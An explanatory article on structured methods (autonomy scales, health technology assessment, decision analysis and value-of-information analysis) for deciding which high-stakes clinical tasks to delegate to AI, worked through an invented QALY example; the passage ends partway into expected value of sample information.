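# Structured methods for deciding which high-stakes tasks should not be delegated to AI

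## What it means to delegate a task to AI

Delegating a task to an artificial intelligence (AI) system means letting it carry out a decision or action without a person approving that particular case. A clinic has delegated a prescription renewal if its software renews the prescription by itself, but not if the software fills in the form and a doctor reads and signs it. For many tasks the distinction is mostly a matter of convenience, but when lives, liberty or large sums of money depend on the outcome, someone such as a regulator, hospital board or insurer has to decide beforehand what the system may do without approval.

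For any given task, the responsible body can leave the work to people, have an AI do it under human review, or delegate it to the AI without such review. Under human review, a person must approve the AI's output, or can correct it, before it takes effect. Most formal methods for choosing between options like these predate the AI systems. Some add up expected benefits and harms, some estimate the value of waiting for more evidence, and some guard against the worst case. Others use fixed rules or scoring schemes to keep certain kinds of task with people, regardless of the calculated benefits and harms. Health care has the most developed of these methods and has begun to face the choice seriously.

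Delegation to AI has only begun in medicine. In June 2026, *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* described clinical AI agents (systems that carry out several steps of a job on their own) as still substantially under human supervision. It also found that existing frameworks give no clear rule for how oversight should change as autonomy grows. In an early exception, a Utah pilot described in Sheppard Mullin's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* has let an AI system renew prescriptions since January 2026.

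### Where review ends and delegation begins

The middle option is the hardest to define. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) calls "human-in-the-loop" a concept that is "widely endorsed but poorly defined", and related terms are no clearer. In an AMIA chart, a human "on the loop" supervises an independently acting AI and intervenes if needed. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails*, an online book chapter on clinical agents, uses the same phrase for someone who reads the logs afterwards, which is quite a different job from supervising the AI as it acts.

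A draft law that Utah posted on 24 November 2026 sets a much stricter standard for human review. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) reports that review counts as meaningful under the draft only if a licensed provider evaluates the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches that patient, and has the authority to change or reject it. Checking a sample, checking afterwards, or confirming only that the system ran or that a form is complete does not count. The draft also rules out review by clinicians who are too overloaded, rushed or poorly informed to judge each output properly, and any arrangement in which the output goes ahead unless the clinician stops it. This last arrangement is a borderline case, because nobody approves the output but somebody could have corrected it in time. It would count as human review in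 the broad sense given above, but not under Utah's draft.

A task can also be divided between a person and an AI. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (2025) describes two usual ways of pairing a clinician with an AI. The clinician either assesses the case before seeing the AI's output or has the output from the start, but makes every decision both ways. The paper instead proposes letting the AI act alone on some cases and support clinicians on the rest. It may therefore be more useful to ask which cases to delegate than whether to delegate the whole task. The AI may be able to handle the easy nine tenths, for example, if someone can identify those cases in advance.

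### Five levels of clinical autonomy

*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) provides the most useful recent scale, which has five levels. The right-hand column below applies them to a repeat prescription, an example that does not come from the paper.

| Level | Name | A repeat prescription at this level |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | The system shows the doctor the patient's recent readings |
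| A1 | Advisory decision support | It recommends renewing |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | It prepares the order, and the doctor releases it |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | It issues the order itself, within set limits |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | It manages the drug over months and adjusts the dose |

A level applies to a specific pairing of task and action within a particular workflow, so the same software can be at A1 in one hospital and A3 in another. The level depends on whether the system has the authority to execute the action and whether a person authorises each case. Three other features describe the set-up but do not determine its level: how strongly the system influences the decision, how far ahead its actions reach, and how far its scope can adapt.

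Liu and Liu mark two boundaries on the scale. Between A1 and A2, the system starts preparing actions that are ready to run, but a person must still give explicit, informed authorisation for each one. Between A2 and A3, that requirement is removed. Deciding whether to delegate a task means deciding whether to take this second step. At A2, a wrong order waits for a doctor who may catch the error, whereas at A3 it goes straight to the pharmacy. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* gives the administrative example of an agent that asks insurers to approve treatments in advance, where an error reaches another organisation's computer before anyone checks it. According to the chapter, the variable that matters for safety is the delay between an action and its discovery, and this delay grows with autonomy.

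Other schemes draw the line in much the same place. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* places its critical transition at Level 3, where the AI goes from giving advice to carrying out delegated tasks. Utah's draft, as Nonalgorithmic describes it, defines three kinds of system. "Assistive" systems take no clinical action without a provider's decision, "directive" systems act before review under an approved written protocol, and "integrated autonomous" systems diagnose, treat or prescribe without meaningful review. The last two could operate only under a special agreement with the state. The agreement among the three schemes is mild evidence that the line is a natural one, but it is not evidence about outcomes, because all three are still only proposals.

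A level is also a poor guide to how bad a mistake would be. The prior-approval agent does paperwork, yet the same chapter rates its risk as substantial, because risk does not rise steadily along the scale. Liu and Liu caution that their worked cases illustrate how to classify a system and do not establish that any system is reliable, and that nobody has yet tested whether independent raters would agree on the levels. They regard greater autonomy as optional, with A1 or A2 sometimes the right place to stay. To move a system up, they would want a written record of what it may do and under what conditions, plus a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

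A workflow classified as A2 can be close to A3 in practice. A doctor who signs three hundred prepared orders in an afternoon without reading them, for example, has not given informed authorisation. How useful the A2–A3 boundary is therefore depends on whether human review works, which is an empirical question.

### How an AI system goes wrong

A failure mode is a particular way a system goes wrong. Alami, Lehoux and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Health Technology Assessment*, distinguish four sources of trouble in clinical AI: poor training data, a flaw in the code, decision criteria that not everyone would accept, and new situations the system cannot adapt to even when its data and code are good. They add that a defective AI can repeat its error on a great many patients, whereas a clinician's error affects only one.

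The fourth source is closely related to distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system was built or tested on and the cases it is used on. Alami and colleagues describe an AI application that developers had trained on data from two American hospitals and that performed poorly at a third. It had relied on image features that came from the first two hospitals' scanners, were invisible to the human eye, and were missing at the third hospital. Tests at the first two hospitals would not have revealed the problem. Patients can also differ. Risk predictions based on the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running American study of heart disease, were too high for some non-white populations and too low for others.

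How much a delegation matters depends on whether it can be undone. A single action can be irreversible, since nobody can take back a dose that a patient has swallowed. The decision to delegate can also be hard to reverse, for instance if a service has let its trained staff go. The term "irrecoverable cost" covers both cases and means a cost or harm that remains after someone reverses the decision.

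*Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care* (Liu and Liu, 2026) considers single actions by AI that moves physical things, such as surgical tools or the patient's own body. It calls a failure recoverable to the extent that people can detect it, interrupt it, and reverse it or compensate for it clinically, and that its consequences stay within bounds. Under this framework, a system must be competent, but recoverability limits how much authority it gets. A machine that repositions patients in bed and fails the recovery criteria would be restricted, redesigned or refused, however well it usually performs. The framework is conceptual and has not been tested empirically, but it lets an assessor examine irreversibility piece by piece instead of treating it as a yes-or-no label. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (October 2026) concludes that human oversight matters most just before a high-consequence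 or irreversible action, and much less as a nominal sign-off at the end.

### Three methods from before the AI systems

Health technology assessment (HTA) is the systematic comparison of a health technology's benefits, harms, costs and wider effects with those of current practice, to inform a decision on its use. It grew out of technology assessment, a broader American movement of the 1960s and early 1970s. *Defining early health technology assessment* (Goodman, 2025) quotes a 1976 definition of technology assessment that emphasizes effects that are "unintended, indirect, or delayed". The US Office of Technology Assessment published its first report on HTA in the same year (O'Rourke, Oortwijn and Schuller, 2020, *The new definition of health technology assessment*). The main international bodies did not agree on a definition of HTA until 2020. Their definition covers systems and procedures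 as well as drugs and devices, so it includes clinical AI.

The main contribution of health technology assessment (HTA) is the comparator, the existing way of doing the task, against which the assessor judges the new one. Serious errors alone do not rule out an AI, because staff make them too. Assessors commonly count benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is one year of life in full health. Net benefit is benefits minus harms and costs, all expressed in one unit, though not everything can be expressed that way. The HTA Core Model, a checklist that European agencies use, covers nine domains, including safety, cost, ethics, law and organisation, but does not produce an overall judgement. Kemper, Erenstein and colleagues (2024), in *ESR Essentials*, argue that it falls short for AI in radiology, partly because such systems learn their own logic from examples and how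 they reach a result is often unclear. Goodman also argues that HTA in practice has narrowed since the 1970s and crowded out indirect and delayed effects, which seems an unfortunate loss for assessing AI.

In decision analysis, the analyst lists the options, the possible outcomes of each, and how probable and valuable each outcome is, usually in a branching tree. *What is a clinical decision analysis study?* describes the conclusion as an "average expected result" for each option. The method takes its mathematics from statistical decision theory and its name from Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford. Raiffa's *Decision Analysis* lists Howard's 1966 paper as the first in print to refer to the field. According to *Engineering Good Decisions* (2026), a tribute from INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, the field began when a participant in a seminar Howard was teaching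 at General Electric asked whether the material could help with a decision about nuclear waste. Howard said "Of course" and spent the night wondering how it could.

Howard also held that a probability expresses what a person knows and need not be a counted frequency. An analyst can therefore estimate the probability that a particular AI system has a hidden fault, even without a long series of identical systems to count, though the estimate may not deserve much trust. In medicine, *Medical decision analysis for personalized oncology at the patient bedside* dates the first proposal to use decision theory to 1959 and reports that health economists now use it widely but doctors at the bedside do not.

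Value of information analysis estimates how much it would be worth to learn more before making a choice. That value is the expected gain from being able to change the choice, so a study that could not change it is worth nothing to the person choosing. *Population-level intervention and information collection in dynamic healthcare policy* traces the approach to Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer, whose joint book appeared in 1961. Their method is Bayesian, meaning that it starts from a probability and revises it as evidence comes in. *Value of Information Analysis for Research Decisions*, a task-force report from ISPOR, a society for health economics, explains why the analysis matters to health services. Under a fixed budget, a wrong choice made in uncertainty harms some patients' health, so analysts can calculate the value of evidence that makes a wrong choice less likely. An organization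 that pays for another six months of testing an AI system is buying this kind of evidence.

### An invented example

One example is enough to show how the methods differ. All its numbers are invented.

A hypothetical health service handles 100,000 cases a year of a routine task where mistakes can do serious harm. Having people do the task costs £30 a case, and they make 5 serious errors per 10,000 cases. Having the AI do it alone costs £5 a case. Its error rate depends on whether it has a hidden fault, which nobody can tell at the outset. With probability 0.9 it has no such fault and makes 2 serious errors per 10,000 cases (the good state). With probability 0.1 it has the fault and makes 40 (the bad state). The fault could be a distribution shift like the one in the three-hospital example, which no test caught and which shows up only in use.

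A serious error counts as a loss of one QALY, and £25,000 saved counts as a gain of one QALY, because a service with a fixed budget can spend the savings on other patients. Health bodies often judge new treatments against a threshold of this type. *Population-level intervention and information collection in dynamic healthcare policy* explains the threshold as an approximation to the budget's shadow price, which is roughly what the last pounds in the budget would buy elsewhere.

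Delegation saves £25 a case, or £2.5 million a year, and at £25,000 per QALY that comes to 100 QALYs in either state. The errors make the difference. People make 50 serious errors a year, the sound AI would make 20 and the faulty one 400. Per year, then:

- Good state: 100 + (50 − 20) = **+130 QALYs**
- Bad state: 100 + (50 − 400) = **−250 QALYs**

Payoffs are measured relative to keeping the task with humans, which is set at zero even though the 50 errors still happen every year. Each probability is the chance that the whole system is in a given state, not the share of cases affected, so in the bad state all 100,000 patients get the faulty version. Neither payoff covers using the AI under human review, which would have its own cost and error rate.

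## Comparing expected benefits and harms

The simplest way to settle the invented case is to weight the payoffs of the good and bad states by their probabilities and add the results:

0.9 × 130 − 0.1 × 250 = 117 − 25 = **+92 QALYs a year**

By this calculation, the health service should delegate, even if the 10% figure is considerably too low. If *p* is the probability of the hidden fault, the expected benefit of delegating exceeds the expected harm as long as 130 × (1 − *p*) is larger than 250 × *p*, which is true when *p* is below 130/380, or about 34%.

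The calculation favours the change even though it will, on average, harm eight more people a year. The staff make 50 serious errors a year, and the probability-weighted average for the AI is 58.

### The case for going by the total

The calculation rests on the view that a task should stay with people only if delegating it has the lower expected net benefit. The best argument for this view is that keeping a task human also harms people. If the AI is in fact sound, refusing it means 30 more serious errors every year. A patient injured by a tired clinician loses as much as one injured by software, but nobody will hold an inquiry into these extra errors because they look like the normal failure rate of care.

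The same argument counts against safety margins. Suppose a board will delegate only to an AI that at least halves the error rate. It would then reject an AI that would cut errors by 40% at no extra cost, accepting 20 avoidable errors a year to keep its margin. The board may have a good reason, such as distrust of the 40% figure, but that distrust belongs in the probabilities, where others can see and dispute it.

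Another argument for following the expected value is that a large health service makes many such choices, so the good and bad outcomes should roughly cancel out and the total should beat that of a more cautious policy. This argument is weaker for AI than for drugs, because many AI products may rely on the same few general-purpose models, and one fault could affect dozens of services at once. Shared faults don't change the expected total, but they make the service much less likely to get close to it. The point about unseen victims doesn't depend on averaging, so it is the one critics have to answer.

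The rule as stated compares delegating now with not delegating. Deciding whether to gather more evidence first requires a separate calculation, which starts from the expected value of perfect information (EVPI).

### Whether savings may pay for extra harm

The 92 QALYs are a gain of 100 from the money saved minus a loss of 8 from the extra errors. Without the money, delegation gains 30 QALYs in the good state and loses 350 in the bad one, so it does net harm once the fault's probability exceeds 30/380, or about 8%. The example assumes 10%, so leaving out the money reverses the decision. The decision therefore depends on whether the £2.5 million saved each year may be counted as a health benefit.

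The argument for counting it is that the 100 QALYs would also go to patients. Health bodies already make this trade-off whenever they turn down an expensive drug that works, so anyone who wants to forbid it only for AI needs a reason specific to AI.

The expected savings may never appear. Hill, Pulsford and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier artificial intelligence and health technology assessment* that staff time saved often spreads thinly over other work and yields neither cash nor better health. In the invented case, delegation breaks even when only 8% of the savings reach patients. If a pound buys half as much health as assumed, the gain is still 42 QALYs. The service could spend up to £2.3 million a year on monitoring the AI before the advantage disappeared.

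The moral worry is harder to dismiss, because the people who gain from the savings are mostly not the people who suffer the errors. An assessor can at least show how heavily errors must be weighted to reverse the decision. If every serious error, whoever makes it, counts for more than the same loss of health elsewhere, the weight must exceed 12.5. If only the AI's errors count for more, a weight of about 2.6 is enough. Many people who would reject the first weight would accept the second. It seems best to publish the calculation with and without the savings, and to count the savings only where the service can say what they will fund.

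### Where the numbers come from

In a real assessment, the assessor has to work out the payoffs, starting by specifying the system. In a report for the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises England's health service on which treatments are worth paying for, Hill and colleagues say this specification should cover the underlying model, the software that coordinates it, the documents it draws on, its standing instructions, its safety filters, its users, its links to other systems and the points at which a person checks it. Their example is an AI that helps with medical notes. One hospital uses it to draft notes that a clinician edits and signs, while another lets the same product fill in the record by itself and trigger follow-up actions unless someone stops it, so a study of the first arrangement provides little evidence about the safety of the second.

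The next step is to choose the comparator, which should be the task as staff actually do it. That can be hard to establish, since some clinicians already use general-purpose chatbots without their employer's approval. The choice matters a great deal. *The value for money of artificial intelligence-empowered precision medicine* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 48 economic evaluations and found that net benefit was $665 a patient lower when the comparator was the best available alternative than when it was standard care or nothing.

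The opposite mistake is to compare the AI with a flawless human. *Health Economic Considerations for the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* reviews 18 evaluations of AI that looks for diabetic eye disease. One of them, a 2025 American model of screening in children, assumed that the AI finds 89.3% of cases and correctly clears 88.2% of healthy patients, compared with 33% and 95% for manual grading. Under these assumptions, the AI misses about 11% of cases, which looks poor against a perfect grader but is far lower than the 67% that manual grading misses.

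The assessor then models the care pathway, which is everything that follows from the AI's output. A decision tree is enough for short sequences. For long illnesses, analysts often use a Markov model, which moves an imaginary group of patients between states such as "well", "ill" and "dead" in yearly or monthly steps. Each link in the pathway needs its own evidence. For a claim that an AI saves time, Hill and colleagues would ask how much of the saving remains after human checking, how the service uses that time, how that changes patients' health, and how uncertain each link is. An AI that detects more disease also creates more follow-up tests, which cost money and can overload the clinics that do them.

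To value the results, Zhang and colleagues use the standard formula:

Net monetary benefit = (extra QALYs × value of a QALY) − extra cost

In the invented case this gives (−8 × £25,000) − (−£2.5 million) = £2.3 million, which is the same 92 QALYs expressed in pounds. The costs should include the licence as well as monitoring the system, auditing its outputs, testing each update, responding to incidents and retraining staff. Most of these additional costs recur every year.

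The last step is probabilistic sensitivity analysis. The assessor gives each uncertain input a range of values and their probabilities. A computer then draws one value for each input, calculates the net benefit, and repeats this thousands of times. In the invented case, about 90% of the runs would give +130 and 10% would give −250. The 90% chance that delegation is better isn't enough to decide the question, because an expected-value decision depends on the average. If the faulty AI would lose 1,500 QALYs instead of 250, delegation would still be better in 90% of runs, but the average would fall to 117 − 150 = −33. The rare bad runs therefore need as much care as the common good ones. The analysis also covers only the uncertainties included in the model, so it will miss a hidden fault if the model has no branch for one.

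### Decision curves

Many medical AI systems do one narrower thing, which is to flag patients who may need a test or treatment. For these there is a simpler measure, also called net benefit, which Vickers and colleagues introduced in 2006. *Optimizing Clinical Decision Making with Decision Curve Analysis* gives the formula:

Net benefit = TP/*n* − (FP/*n*) × *p*ₜ/(1 − *p*ₜ)

Here *n* is the number of patients, TP (true positives) is the number correctly flagged, and FP (false positives) is the number incorrectly flagged. The threshold *p*ₜ is the lowest risk of disease at which a clinician would act. Its odds, *p*ₜ/(1 − *p*ₜ), determine the weight of each false positive. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* explains that a 5% threshold implies that leaving the disease untreated is 19 times worse than treating someone needlessly, so each false positive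 cancels one nineteenth of a true positive.

Another invented example shows why the threshold matters. Of 1,000 patients, 100 have a disease. An AI flags 80 of those 100 and 150 healthy people, while clinicians flag 70 of the 100 and 50 healthy people.

| Who is flagged | Net benefit at a 5% threshold | Net benefit at a 20% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's choice | 0.072 | 0.043 |
| The clinicians' choice | 0.067 | 0.058 |
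| Everyone | 0.053 | −0.125 |
| No one | 0 | 0 |

The AI finds ten more cases but raises 100 more false alarms. This is worthwhile only if a missed case is more than ten times as bad as a false alarm, which corresponds to a threshold below about 9%. Accuracy figures cannot settle the question, because the disagreement is about how bad the two errors are. A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds, so readers can look up the net benefit at their own threshold.

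*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) reviews 32 performance measures and recommends that every study report a few of them, including a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit with a decision curve. These curves usually compare a model only with treating everyone and treating no one, as *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* does for opioid misuse screening. A service considering delegation also needs to plot the net benefit of its own clinicians' decisions, and most services would have to collect new data to do so. Net benefit also leaves out staff costs and treats every case of a given error as equally bad, so it can be only one part of a full assessment.

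### When the system changes after the assessment

All of this assumes that the system in use is still the one that was assessed. The February 2026 report by Hill and colleagues is mainly about what happens when that assumption fails. They belong to NICE's Decision Support Unit at the University of Sheffield, and NICE is not bound by their advice. They define "frontier AI" as systems that behave more like an evolving service than a fixed product. The definition covers a general-purpose assistant inside the patient record that can summarise, draft and trigger actions, but not a locked program that answers one yes-or-no question about a chest X-ray.

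The supplier of such a system may swap the underlying model, reword its instructions or adjust its safety filters, and the hospital may connect it to new data or move it to a different point in the workflow. Several of these changes can happen at once without altering the product's name or even its stated version. Hill and colleagues call the result evidence decay, in which a good study gradually stops describing the system in use. Evidence about drugs ages too, because patients and rival treatments change, but the drug itself stays the same.

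In the invented example, suppose the supplier updates the AI every month, and each update has a 2% chance of introducing the serious fault, which nobody then notices. The probability of the bad state rises from 10% to about 29% after twelve updates and passes the 34% break-even point with the sixteenth. A decision that was right at the start has become wrong in the second year, though no single update looked alarming. Updates can also remove faults, and the 2% is a guess, but an assessment that uses a single fixed probability still can't be relied on for long.

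In response, Hill and colleagues propose tying guidance to a particular version, configuration and scope of use. Changes such as a new patient group, weaker safeguards or more autonomy would always prompt a review, as would warning signs from practice. They describe a triage tool that at first flags urgent patients for a clinician but, after a change of settings, lets lower-risk patients bypass the clinician. On Liu and Liu's scale, the tool has moved from advice to delegated action, and under the proposal the original guidance would no longer cover it. Suppliers would also submit a plan setting out the changes they expect and how they will test them, modelled on one that the US Food and Drug Administration already uses.

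Setting the triggers is difficult. Triggers that are too strict give suppliers a reason to make quiet changes that avoid a review, while ones that are too loose let important changes through. Reviews also have to happen, but Hill and colleagues concede that, in its guidance on drugs and devices, NICE often promised a review after a set period and seldom carried one out.

The most important recommendation for delegation is to assess the AI and the people around it as one system, because the risks and savings depend on how closely a clinician supervises the AI. For systems that act partly on their own, the assessment would specify which tasks they do unaided, where a person must confirm, and how the system indicates uncertainty. Monitoring would then include how often staff override the AI and how often it fails to refer a case to staff when it should.

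Where the evidence is thin, NICE could recommend limited use on conditions, as it already does for some cancer drugs. The service would collect agreed data, and NICE would review the recommendation on a set date. Use would have to be reviewed, restricted or withdrawn if it met stop criteria fixed in advance, such as a formal safety warning or a failure to carry out the agreed monitoring. This kind of recommendation is less restrictive than an only-in-research verdict, which confines a technology to a study.

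The report's diagnosis is convincing, but its programme is less secure because many of the recommendations depend on one of the hardest to carry out. Hill and colleagues rate assessing people and AI together as feasible soon and version-bound guidance as moderately feasible. They put the detailed system specification among the hardest and slowest changes, although they acknowledge that many of the other recommendations rest on it. It is difficult to see how NICE could bind guidance to a configuration that nobody is yet required to describe. The proposals are also untried, and only two of the 37 documents behind them were early studies of highly autonomous systems.

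### Checklists written for AI

Other researchers have tried to adapt HTA by widening its list of topics. *Health technology assessment framework for artificial intelligence-based technologies* (Di Bidino, Daugbjerg and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 46 experts, nearly all of them European, on 65 topics. It used the Delphi method, in which the panel votes, sees the results and votes again. A topic counted as critical if at least 70% of the panel gave it seven or more points out of nine. Forty-eight topics passed, including 14 of the 20 that the researchers had added to the HTA Core Model. The accuracy of the AI ranked highest, at 98%, followed by patient safety and the ethical balance of benefit and harm, at 96% each.

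Describing the uncertainty in the economic results only just passed, with 70%, although that uncertainty decides the invented case. Organisational aspects ranked last among the domains, whereas Hill and colleagues think an AI's safety depends heavily on workflow and oversight. Only 16 panel members had practical experience of assessing or introducing medical AI. The panel voted between April 2022 and January 2023, so its ranking is a fairly early record of expert opinion.

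The Model for Assessing the Value of AI (MAS-AI), a Danish framework from 2022, divides assessment into two steps. Assessors first describe the health problem and the technology and consider the ethics and the law. They then consider safety, clinical effects, economics, organisation and patients. Five further questions concern how the developers built the system. *Value assessment of artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (Fasterholdt, Naghavi-Behzad and colleagues, 2022), a literature review that preceded MAS-AI, found that only 15 of 86 papers on the subject assessed an actual system. Safety came up in only a fifth of the papers, less often than any other main topic.

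*Applying the Model for Assessing the Value of AI (MAS-AI) Framework* (Bellini, Calabrò and colleagues, 2025) tests the framework on software for scheduling operations at a hospital in Parma, Italy. The team filled in every domain and concluded that the framework works beyond medical imaging. The safety entry covers Wi-Fi encryption, access controls, backup disks and compatibility with the hospital's equipment, but does not address what happens to a patient if the software schedules an operation badly. The hospital had not yet started using the system, so perhaps there was little to report. Still, the example shows that a team can complete a checklist in good faith without asking how the system might hurt someone.

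Studies of AI-based medical devices often seem to leave out safety. *Suitability of the Current Health Technology Assessment* (Farah, Borget and colleagues, 2024) cites a review in which only 9% of such studies evaluated it.

### What economic evaluations have found and left out

Across the published studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, 89% of the main analyses found that the AI either saved money or was worth its cost. The median gain was small, at 0.006 QALYs a patient (about two days of full health), together with a saving of $26. Three of the four unfavourable results came from Brazil, China and Malawi.

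There are reasons to discount the 89%. Most of the evaluations relied on modelling, and only 16% drew on trials or studies of real use. Over a third of the models did not compare the AI with the best alternative. Zhang and colleagues also worry that company funding inflates results. Company-funded studies reported $248 more net benefit per patient, but the confidence interval runs from −$972 to $1,469, so the data don't establish such an effect. The review stops at 2023 and covers an older generation of tools, mostly for reading images and predicting risk. It includes no generative AI, the kind behind today's chatbots and agents.

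The studies' omissions bear more directly on delegation. Only 6 of 50 datasets allowed for clinicians not following the AI's advice. A model without this allowance in effect assumes that they always follow it, which is close to modelling delegation. None of the 48 evaluations discussed user safety or who is liable when the AI is wrong. *Systematic review of cost effectiveness and budget impact of artificial intelligence* (El Arab and Al Moosa, 2025) covers 19 studies, many of them on similar tools, and reports that only four counted indirect costs. It also notes that models which hold the AI's performance constant may overstate its benefits.

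A few of those studies come close to addressing who should do a task. In Los Angeles County, an economic model compared software that remotely checks whether tuberculosis patients take their medicine with the usual practice of having a health worker watch them. The software saved about $2,226 per patient, with slightly more QALYs (1.05 against 1.03). In rural China, AI screening for diabetic eye disease cost less and worked better than screening by ophthalmologists. In Brazil, AI screening for the same disease cost more and achieved about the same results. The answer seems to depend heavily on the cost and number of local staff, which is a reason to be wary of general verdicts on a product.

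### From the product to the task

Most of these assessments are about whether a hospital should buy a product. A hospital could have excellent reasons to buy a product without having any to let it act alone. To decide about delegation, assessors have to treat each level of authority as a separate option with its own costs and errors.

Human review is the option most often missing from the calculation. Suppose a review in the invented case costs £10 on top of the AI's £5 and catches a fraction *q* of the AI's serious errors, where *q* is the same in both states.

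| Option | Cost per case | Expected serious errors a year | Expected net benefit (QALYs a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | £30 | 50 | 0 |
| AI under human review | £15 | 58 × (1 − *q*) | 52 + 58 × *q* |
| AI alone | £5 | 58 | +92 |

Review beats delegation if *q*, the share of the AI's errors that reviewers catch, is above about 69%. Below that, the reviewers cost more than they save, at least if savings are counted in full. This threshold can't be calculated from a product assessment that reports only the AI's accuracy, and trials of people and AI working together are needed to show whether real reviewers catch that many errors.

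The assessment also needs the staff's own serious error rate on the same kind of cases, which many services have never measured, and an explicit probability that the AI has a fault affecting everyone at once, with the grounds for it. In the invented case, leaving out the fault would give an expected gain of 130 QALYs a year, with 20 errors, instead of the correct expected values of 92 QALYs and 58 errors. The assessor should also break the results down by type of case, so that the service can delegate only some types, and estimate how long a fault would go unnoticed. The loss of 250 QALYs assumes a full year. It would be about 21 if the service discovered the fault after a month and could immediately return the work to its staff.

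## Measuring what further evidence is worth

The expected harm in the invented case comes entirely from the 10% chance of a hidden fault, and nobody has measured that chance. The health service could delegate based on its best guess or pay for a study first. In value-of-information analysis, whether to delegate now depends only on expected net benefit, however uncertain the estimates. Whether to study the AI further is a separate question, which depends on how likely the results are to change that decision, how much the change would gain, what the study would cost, and how much delay it would cause.

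The best reason to ask first whether a study could change the decision is that "we need more evidence" sounds prudent however much evidence there already is. A study that could not change the decision uses money and staff time that could have gone to patients, and if the AI is sound, each month of waiting loses about 11 QALYs. Vickers, Van Claster and colleagues (2023), in *Decision curve analysis*, point out that people have used calls for further research to avoid acting, most notoriously on tobacco and pollution. But a service that delegates without asking may miss a cheap check that would have spared its patients 350 extra errors a year. Anyone arguing for or against another study should be able to say which result would change the decision.

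### The most that research could add

The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the expected net benefit of choosing after learning the truth, minus that of the best choice available now. A service that knew the truth would delegate to a sound AI, for +130 QALYs a year, and would leave the work with people if the AI were faulty, for 0. Choosing that way is worth 0.9 × 130 + 0.1 × 0 = 117 on average. The best choice now is to delegate, which is worth 92, so the EVPI is:

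0.9 × 130 − 92 = **25 QALYs a year**

The 25 QALYs are also the 10% chance of a fault multiplied by the 250 QALYs that the service would avoid losing. At £25,000 per QALY, they are worth £625,000, which is the most that any study of the AI could be worth to a decision that will stand for one year.

In general form:

EVPI = E[max NB(*d*, θ)] − max E[NB(*d*, θ)]

NB is net benefit, *d* is the option chosen, θ (theta) is the unknown facts, E is the average over everything that might be true, and max means choosing the best option. The two terms differ only in whether the option is chosen after or before the facts are known.

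With many uncertain inputs, analysts use the same repeated random draws as in probabilistic sensitivity analysis, a technique known as Monte Carlo calculation:

1. In each round, record the net benefit of whichever option is best for the values drawn.
2. Average the recorded figures over all the rounds.
3. Average each option's own net benefit over all the rounds, and take the best of these averages.
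4. Subtract the result of step 3 from that of step 2.

In 10,000 rounds of the invented case, delegation would be the better option about 9,000 times, with a value of +130, and leaving the task to people would be better the other 1,000 times, with a value of 0. The recorded values of the better option average 117, and delegation averages 92 across all rounds, so the difference is again 25.

*Cost-effectiveness of direct surgery versus preoperative octreotide therapy* explains that analysts calculate the value for everyone affected by multiplying the value per patient by the number of patients over the effective lifetime of the treatment. If the delegation decision stands for five years and the findings stay true, perfect information is worth 125 QALYs. Rothery, Claxton and colleagues (2017), in *Characterising uncertainty in the assessment of medical devices*, caution that research findings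 about a device lose their value once something better replaces it. This problem is worse for AI systems that change with every update. If the findings describe the system for only three months, perfect information is worth about 6 QALYs.

### Which uncertainty to study

The same calculation works for one input at a time. The result is the expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI):

EVPPI(φ) = E[max E(NB(*d*) | φ)] − max E[NB(*d*)]

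Here φ (phi) is the input that the research would settle, and the inner average runs over everything that would remain unknown.

Suppose the service also doubts the savings, and thinks it equally likely that all of the money or none of it will reach patients. The expected gain from delegating falls from 92 to 42 QALYs a year. Finding out whether the savings will reach patients is worth only 4 QALYs a year, because delegating without them loses 8. Finding out whether the AI has the fault is worth 30. Finding out both is still worth 30, since a sound AI is worth having with or without the savings. The values of resolving each uncertainty separately therefore do not have to add up to the value of resolving them together.

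In real evaluations, a single uncertainty can account for even more of the value of further evidence. *Cost-Effectiveness of App-Guided Self-Management for Posttraumatic Stress*, an evaluation of a Swedish self-help app, put the EVPI at about 5.4 million kronor. Certainty about the app's effect on health care use would be worth 4.9 million kronor, and certainty about its effect on QALYs only 12 kronor. The app saved an average of about 46,000 kronor per person. At the bottom of the confidence interval for QALYs, the loss of health would be worth about 11,000 kronor, so almost nothing researchers could learn about health would reverse the choice.

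Research is worth most where the decision is closest. In the invented case with full savings, the EVPI changes with the probability of the fault as follows:

| Probability of the fault | Best choice now | Expected net benefit of that choice | EVPI (QALYs a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Delegate | 126 | 2.5 |
| 10% | Delegate | 92 | 25 |
| 20% | Delegate | 54 | 50 |
| 34% (break-even) | Either | 0 | 86 |
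| 50% | People | 0 | 65 |
| 80% | People | 0 | 26 |

Below the break-even point, the service delegates the task, so research can help only by exposing a fault, and the EVPI rises with the fault's probability (250 × *p*). Above it, the service keeps the task with people, so research can help only by showing that the AI is sound, and the EVPI falls as the fault becomes more likely (130 × (1 − *p*)). A study would therefore be a poor use of money both for an enthusiast who puts the probability of the fault at 1% and for a sceptic who puts it at 99%. The curve also shows when to test again. If monthly updates raise the probability of the fault from 10% to 29% in a year, delegation is still the better choice, but the EVPI almost triples, to 73.

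### What an actual study would add

Real studies give only partial information. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is the worth of a study of a given design and size:

EVSI = E[max E(NB(*d*) | data)] − max E[NB(*d*)]

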